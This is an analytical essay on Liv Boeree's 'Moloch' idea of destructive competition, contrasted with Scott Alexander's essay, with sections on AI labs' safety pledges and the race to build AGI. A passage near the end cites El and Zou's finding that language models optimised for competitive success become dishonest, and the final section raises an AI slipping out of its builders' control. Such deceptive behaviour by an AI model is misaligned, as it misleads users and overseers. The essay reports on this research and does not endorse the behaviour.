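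Her point about information involves a short calculation. Suppose a runner has 30 opponents and thinks each has a 5 percent chance of doping. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one is doping is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. The runner can easily decide that the race is already unfair and take drugs too. An AI company with five rivals would reach a similar figure, 76 percent, if it gave each a 25 percent chance of cutting corners on safety. Outside inspection could lower these suspicions, but a rival's promise to behave well does so only if the company believes it.

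### What became of the promises?

In the talk, Boeree credits three companies. Topol recalls that she mentioned OpenAI's promise to put 20 percent of its resources into alignment, and also praised Anthropic and DeepMind. A summary posted under her forum message says she praised Anthropic for its scaling policy, a set of rules for when the company may build more powerful models. Topol mentions DeepMind's scientific achievements, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Boeree was cautious about all this at the time, and said that so far it was mostly words.

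In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share.

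Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about eight months, which is some evidence that a race to the top can begin. But a company gives up far less by publishing a framework than by stopping work while its rivals continue. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that critics cited this decision against the company that November.

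These two cases do not prove that competition was the cause, since companies also break promises because of internal quarrels or a change of mind. They do show that a voluntary promise guarantees little, since each company had made its promise alone and could withdraw it without penalty.

A joint agreement removes part of the difficulty. In September 2026 the White House brokered an accord with leading AI companies. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Paying for an audit doesn't put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals pay for one too, and auditors could supply some of the information that Boeree thinks competitors need. However, the commitments are voluntary, and hiring an auditor costs much less than delaying a model.

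### How far did her version travel?

In 2023 Boeree started the Win-Win Podcast, where she asks philosophers, athletes, scientists and chief executives how competition works in their fields and how to turn win-lose contests into win-win ones. The exact start date is unclear. She counts her conversation with Schmachtenberger, a video dated 30 March, as the first episode, but Clearer Thinking still called the podcast "newly launched" in November. She probably published the conversation as a video first and made it the first episode later, since another version of its description presents it as part of a series on Moloch and does not mention a podcast.

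The conversation with Schmachtenberger lasts about an hour and a half and had 265,987 views on YouTube at one count, a large audience for such an abstract discussion. Boeree also took the idea to other people's audiences. In March 2023 she discussed beauty filters, scientific citations and AI in the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023). In May, at an event run by Summit, she and Tristan Harris, founder of the Center for Humane Technology, traced climate change, political polarization and the race to AGI to the same bad incentives. In December she talked about the media in TRIGGERnometry's *How the Media Broke the World* (2023).

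It is harder to show that people learned the name from Boeree. She was a guest on *Why Can't We Have Nice Things*, an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, which described her in a blurb as one of the few people teaching the lessons of Moloch. But Bankless had already made an episode called *Slaying Moloch*, and the writer Sarah Wilson had published a post about Moloch before interviewing Boeree for *LIV BOEREE*. Both shows recommend Alexander's essay alongside Boeree's videos, so her appearances also pointed listeners to her source. El and Zou's title shows that the name has reached AI research, but not that Boeree brought it there.

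Topol, a cardiologist, is a clearer example of someone she reached. He met her at the TED conference and interviewed her the following January. (The published transcript is dated January 2023, but they discuss Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, which happened in November 2023, so the year must be 2024.) He expected that many of his listeners had never heard of Moloch traps, asked her to explain them, and told her that seeing AI as one was "exceedingly important".

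## How does Boeree's Moloch differ from Alexander's?

Boeree gave her fullest definition of Moloch in a November 2023 conversation with Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking. She called it the god of unhealthy competition, or of negative-sum games. Greenberg asked whether Moloch could exist in a system with only one party. She said that people disagree, but that "for simplicity" she prefers to define it around systems in which many agents compete for something.

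Alexander's Moloch covers more cases than Boeree's. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks. Nobody there competes for anything, and the citizens are stuck only because each expects the others to kill anyone who breaks the rule. Alexander took the idea from Bostrom, who had mentioned in passing that there could be a dystopia that has no dictator and that even its leaders hate. By Boeree's definition, the country has nothing to do with Moloch. Some of Alexander's other examples are harder to classify by her definition.

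| Alexander's example | What the players compete for | Fit with Boeree's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Country of electric shocks | Nothing | None |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Nothing; each wants a shorter sentence | Poor, though she calls it the simplest case |
| Fish farms | Perhaps customers, but the trap comes from the shared water | Poor, though she uses the example herself |
| Dollar auction | A dollar | Good |
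| Arms race | Military advantage | Good, and one of her standard examples |
| Cancer | Space and nutrients in the body | Good, if cells count as agents |

On Nintil, Artir argues that cancer doesn't belong on Alexander's list, because cells are unaware of incentives and a tumour that kills its host dies too. But a cell can outbreed its neighbours without foresight until the host dies, and Boeree discussed cancer in her Bankless episode. In practice, she uses the name more loosely than she defines it, applying it to coordination problems and tragedies of the commons in general.

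Her answer about one-party systems is more problematic. She said a dystopian dictatorship would probably be the product of Moloch, since the most ruthless contender had won, but a benevolent one would "technically" not be, because the end state is desirable. By that reasoning, the same brutal struggle for power would count as Moloch or not depending on who won.

### When is competition healthy?

Boeree views competition more favorably than Alexander does. She told Bankless that it is neutral, a form of interaction like cooperation. She told Greenberg that she judges it by whether each player's rewards are aligned with the good of the whole. The Olympics meet this standard because people all over the world enjoy them, even though the number of medals is limited. So does the search for the Higgs boson at the physics laboratory CERN, where rival teams raced to find the particle and checked each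 other's results.

Doping can spoil a healthy contest such as the Olympics, and the penalty needed to stop it depends on what share of cheats the testers catch. Suppose an athlete who dopes gains *G* if undetected and loses *L* if caught, and testers catch a share *p* of those who dope. Athletes can expect to lose by doping once *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. If testers catch half the cheats, the penalty need only exceed the gain, but if they catch one in ten, it must be more than nine times the gain.

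Alexander also thinks competition can serve people's values, as in his example of a coffee plantation, but he expects the two to diverge. In a passage quoted on Nintil, he argues that shorter prison terms would be good policy, but that politicians avoid them because a single released convict who kills someone could end a politician's career. Boeree is more hopeful that people can design contests that stay aligned with their values.

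The two also differ on whose interests count. Alexander defines a trap by the harm to the players inside it, while Boeree considers everyone's interests. The difference matters when judging cartels. Artir praises the makers of cathode-ray tubes, the bulky screens in old televisions, for agreeing to cut production when demand fell. The agreement let the manufacturers escape a trap, but it was price-fixing at their customers' expense, and the European Commission fined the companies about €1.5 billion in 2012.

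Greenberg noticed a similar oddity in the prisoner's dilemma, since the public may want both prisoners in jail. Boeree's test works better in such cases because it doesn't count every pact between competitors as a victory over Moloch. But it is harder to apply, since she concedes that it requires moral philosophy. After twelve years of playing poker, she still goes back and forth on whether the game makes the world better.

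### Who starts the race?

Alexander's traps don't require bad motives, as his example of the sweatshop owner shows. Boeree agrees that the tightest traps don't. If Russia has 100 nuclear weapons and the United States has ten, she told Clearer Thinking, the Americans have to build more to protect their citizens.

But Boeree also said she had "extended the definition a little bit" to cover the mindset that often starts the process, that of a few people self-interested enough to do the harmful thing first. She recognizes this mindset in herself, having once been so competitive that missing a trophy or the top mark in an exam made her miserable.

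In a large group, individual character explains who starts a race better than it explains why there is one. If each of Alexander's thousand fish farmers independently had only a 1 percent chance of being willing to switch off a filter first, the probability that nobody would do it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Steve, the farmer who does it in Alexander's example, is tired of paying for his filter and isn't especially ruthless. Among five AI companies with the same 1 percent chance each, however, the chance that any of them would start a race is only about 5 percent. Character matters more when there are few competitors, which supports Boeree's interest in the people who run AI companies.

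But competition also selects for this mindset, so the mindset can be a result of the trap as well as its cause. People who reach the top of a competitive industry probably got there partly because they badly wanted to win, and investors may replace a leader who stops trying.

Boeree's extension puts some blame back on individuals, but she adjusts it to how much choice the trap leaves them, which seems fair. The Cold War powers had little choice, whereas an Instagram user can refuse to use filters. Boeree gained followers by taking a stand against them. Artir goes further and suggests that sweatshop owners may simply not care much about their workers, in which case the owners prefer the bad conditions and no trap excuses them.

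### Why give Moloch a face?

Alexander portrays the system as a demon to show how unlike a demon it is. Boeree told Greenberg that she finds it useful to have "a bad guy with a name and a face", like the last boss in a video game, and she dresses up as Moloch in her videos. Greenberg agreed that people rally more readily against an enemy than against an abstract problem.

There is a good case for Boeree's approach, because the name helps an audience see what arms races and polluted rivers have in common and gives people something to be angry at besides each other. Boeree says that strangers often email her plans to defeat Moloch. She admits that many wouldn't work, but the emails suggest that the character gets people thinking about coordination.

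The drawback of treating Moloch as an enemy is that it makes Moloch seem like something people could find and kill. Critics of the metaphor have argued that failing to coordinate is normal, much as having no cure for a disease is normal until somebody discovers one, and that neither needs a demon to explain it. Each coordination failure needs its own remedy, such as a drug test or a tax on pollution. Alexander warns readers at the start that nobody is in charge, so his irony encourages them to look for the incentives.

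Alexander drops the irony later in the essay, where he writes as though these forces wanted humanity dead and calls for defeating them and taking their place. So the two uses of Moloch overlap more than his opening suggests. Because Boeree also talks about a ruthless mindset, her version carries an extra risk that viewers will identify the demon with a particular chief executive.

### Did parents sacrifice children to win wars?

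In Boeree's story, a cult sacrifices children to Moloch for victory in war, but the Bible never connects sacrifices to Moloch with victory in war. The name appears there several times, mostly in Leviticus, where God forbids the Israelites to give their children to Moloch. Scholars disagree about whether Moloch was a god. The ancient Greek translators often took the word to mean "king", and in 1935 the German scholar Otto Eissfeldt argued from Carthaginian inscriptions that it was the name of a type of sacrifice.

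The war in Boeree's version seems to come from other stories. In the Second Book of Kings, the king of Moab is losing to Israel and its allies, so he sacrifices his eldest son on the city wall and the attackers withdraw. The passage doesn't mention Moloch. The Greek historian Diodorus reports that the Carthaginians sacrificed 200 children from leading families when an army from Syracuse threatened them in 310 BC, which fits the date of around 300 BC that Boeree gave Fridman. He calls the god Cronus, the usual Greek name for Carthage's Baal Hammon. His account may be unreliable, because he wrote more than two centuries later and came from Sicily, where Greeks and Carthaginians had fought for generations.

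Most scholars accept that the Carthaginians sacrificed children, but their inscriptions usually thank the gods for answering a private prayer. Milton made Moloch a great warrior in *Paradise Lost*, and by the nineteenth century writers were using the name for any cause that required excessive sacrifice. Boeree combines all this into the story of a single cult, though she told Fridman that nobody knows whether the cult existed.

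Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* asks why El and Zou call their finding about dishonest language models a bargain with Moloch. The question is a good one because the Bible never says what parents hoped to get in return for sacrificing their children. Even if they hoped to win a war, the legend illustrates only half of a trap. Killing children gives an army no real advantage, so enemies who don't believe in the god have no reason to copy the practice.

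### Is Moloch the source of the biggest problems?

In 2022 Boeree excluded asteroids from the problems she attributed to Moloch. In 2023, when Greenberg asked whether Moloch was a source of many of the world's biggest problems, she replied that "arguably, it's *the* source". She is not always so sweeping. The description of *Tristan Harris and Liv Boeree Talk Game Theory*, a talk from May 2023, uses "most" of the planet's biggest issues, and a summary posted under *TED talk on Moloch and AI* uses "many".

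The stronger claim does not fit all of Boeree's examples. She says cattle farmers on the edge of the Amazon clear the forest because the farmer down the road will do it if they don't. But a farmer who clears land keeps the pasture, while most of the harm falls on other people. This is largely a conflict between farmers and everyone else, and only partly a trap the farmers would like to escape. Artir makes a similar point on Nintil about corporate subsidies, which the companies receiving them do want.

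Climate change fits better, because countries and firms that pay for cleaner energy risk being outcompeted by those that don't. Still, a world government with no rivals would have to choose between cheap fuel now and a stable climate for people not yet born. Central planning has also caused environmental disasters. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton, and most of the sea dried up, although no private firms were competing for the water.

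Other problems hardly involve competition between people. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mainly because of a parasite and the mosquitoes that carry it. Boeree agreed with Greenberg that a serial killer who enjoys hurting people is outside Moloch's scope. When he asked about violent fundamentalism, she said that ideas compete to spread and the winners may be harmful, but she couldn't be certain this was Moloch. If competition between ideas does count, it is hard to see why malaria doesn't.

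Better coordination would help with nearly all these problems. Countries could, for example, spend more together on malaria vaccines. But this doesn't show that coordination failure is the source of them all, since better science would help with nearly all of them too, and few people would call ignorance the source of everything. Boeree's weaker claim, that competition makes many of the biggest problems worse and harder to solve, is well supported. The objection to her stronger claim applies less to Alexander's essay, because his main claim is about where unrestrained competition will eventually lead.

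### WinWin and the Gardener

Boeree invented WinWin by asking what the opposite of Moloch would be. She told Clearer Thinking that this character is carefree and mischievous, loves a contest, and knows when to compete and when to cooperate. Her model is Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert where people play many games and stop one that gets out of hand. (Alexander's emblem of a civilization wasting its talents is Las Vegas, in the same state.)

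Boeree connects WinWin with James Carse's book *Finite and Infinite Games*. In a finite game the aim is to beat the other players, while in an infinite game it is to keep playing. She hopes that if enough people play to keep playing, humanity might outgrow its traps. When Greenberg asked about Game B, she said she was no expert, but that it sounded "very cool" in principle and that she understood it to put cooperation first while leaving room for competition.

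Boeree calls WinWin a "hand-wavy" solution and says she lacks the knowledge to design a rigorous one. Her practical suggestions combine central and decentralized coordination. Her examples of central coordination are the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, and the treaties that helped cut the world's nuclear weapons from about 60,000 to 13,000. For decentralized coordination, she cites gossip, which helped early human groups identify and punish selfish members. She discussed central mechanisms again, and the danger of having too many, with the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn in the Win-Win Podcast episode *Escaping The Moloch Trap*.

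She and Greenberg also discussed technical aids. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so inspectors might confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. The funding site Kickstarter collects pledges only if their total reaches a target, so backers needn't fear paying for something that too few others support, though they may still be tempted to let others pay for something everyone will be able to use.

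Boeree's WinWin tolerates Moloch, unlike Alexander's Gardener, but is powerful enough to "slap it down" when it grows too big. Boeree doesn't say where this power would come from. A shared attitude can't restrain people who don't share it, and an institution that could restrain everybody would be a Gardener that intervenes less.

Boeree's real examples are more modest, with separate treaties and governing bodies for separate contests. This arrangement is safer than one authority over everything, but it doesn't resolve Alexander's worry that outsiders will ignore the rules. The Antarctic Treaty has lasted partly because breaking it has never been very profitable.

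Alexander and Boeree seem to conflict most over AI, but both could be right. Alexander looks to a superintelligence for rescue from the trap, while Boeree treats the race to build one as a leading example of it. His hope depends on the first machine that pulls ahead having good values, and a race leaves its builders less time to make sure it does. His view even gives people a reason to race, because if the first machine will rule permanently, anyone who distrusts their rivals will want to build it before they do. The two disagree more deeply about what should come afterwards, since Alexander wants a power that nobody can ever challenge and Boeree wants the game to continue without a permanent winner.

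### Which traps can awareness end?

Boeree takes hope from the number of people who now understand the problem. Understanding is enough to avoid some traps, such as the dollar auction, another of Alexander's examples. In the standard version, the highest bidder wins a dollar, while the second-highest bidder also pays their bid but gets nothing. A player who has bid 98 cents against a rival's 99 would rather bid a dollar and break even than lose 98 cents. The rival would then rather bid $1.01 and lose one cent than lose 99, and the bidding can climb to $10. Artir's solution is to explain the game before it starts, which should work because anyone who foresees the bidding war does better by staying out.

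The citizens in Alexander's country of electric shocks already hate the system, so understanding it individually would not free them. The fish farmers Steve and Mike know exactly what they are doing to the lake, so awareness could help only indirectly, by winning support for a fine.

The same is true of Boeree's main example of change from below, the abolition of slavery. Slave-owners profited from the system while the people they enslaved suffered, so it was not a trap for the owners. Britain ended slavery in most of its empire by law and compensated the owners, and the United States ended it through a civil war. Moral awareness mattered mainly because it persuaded other people to act against the owners.

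Customers can sometimes change the incentives. Greenberg proposed that social media companies occasionally ask a small share of users how they felt about the last few minutes, and try to improve the answers. Boeree first thought that platforms that didn't ask would outcompete those that did. She then suggested that enough people now regret the time they spend online to reward a company that asked. Her own habits give some reason to doubt this, since she enjoys scrolling through Instagram and regrets it only later.

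With AI, much depends on what people become aware of. If company leaders believe that a careless winner would still benefit from winning, learning that they are in a trap gives them no reason to slow down. If they believe that a careless winner would lose control of its AI and be ruined along with everyone else, each would prefer to hold back as long as the others did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Companies that distrusted one another could still start racing, but they would have a reason to welcome inspectors.
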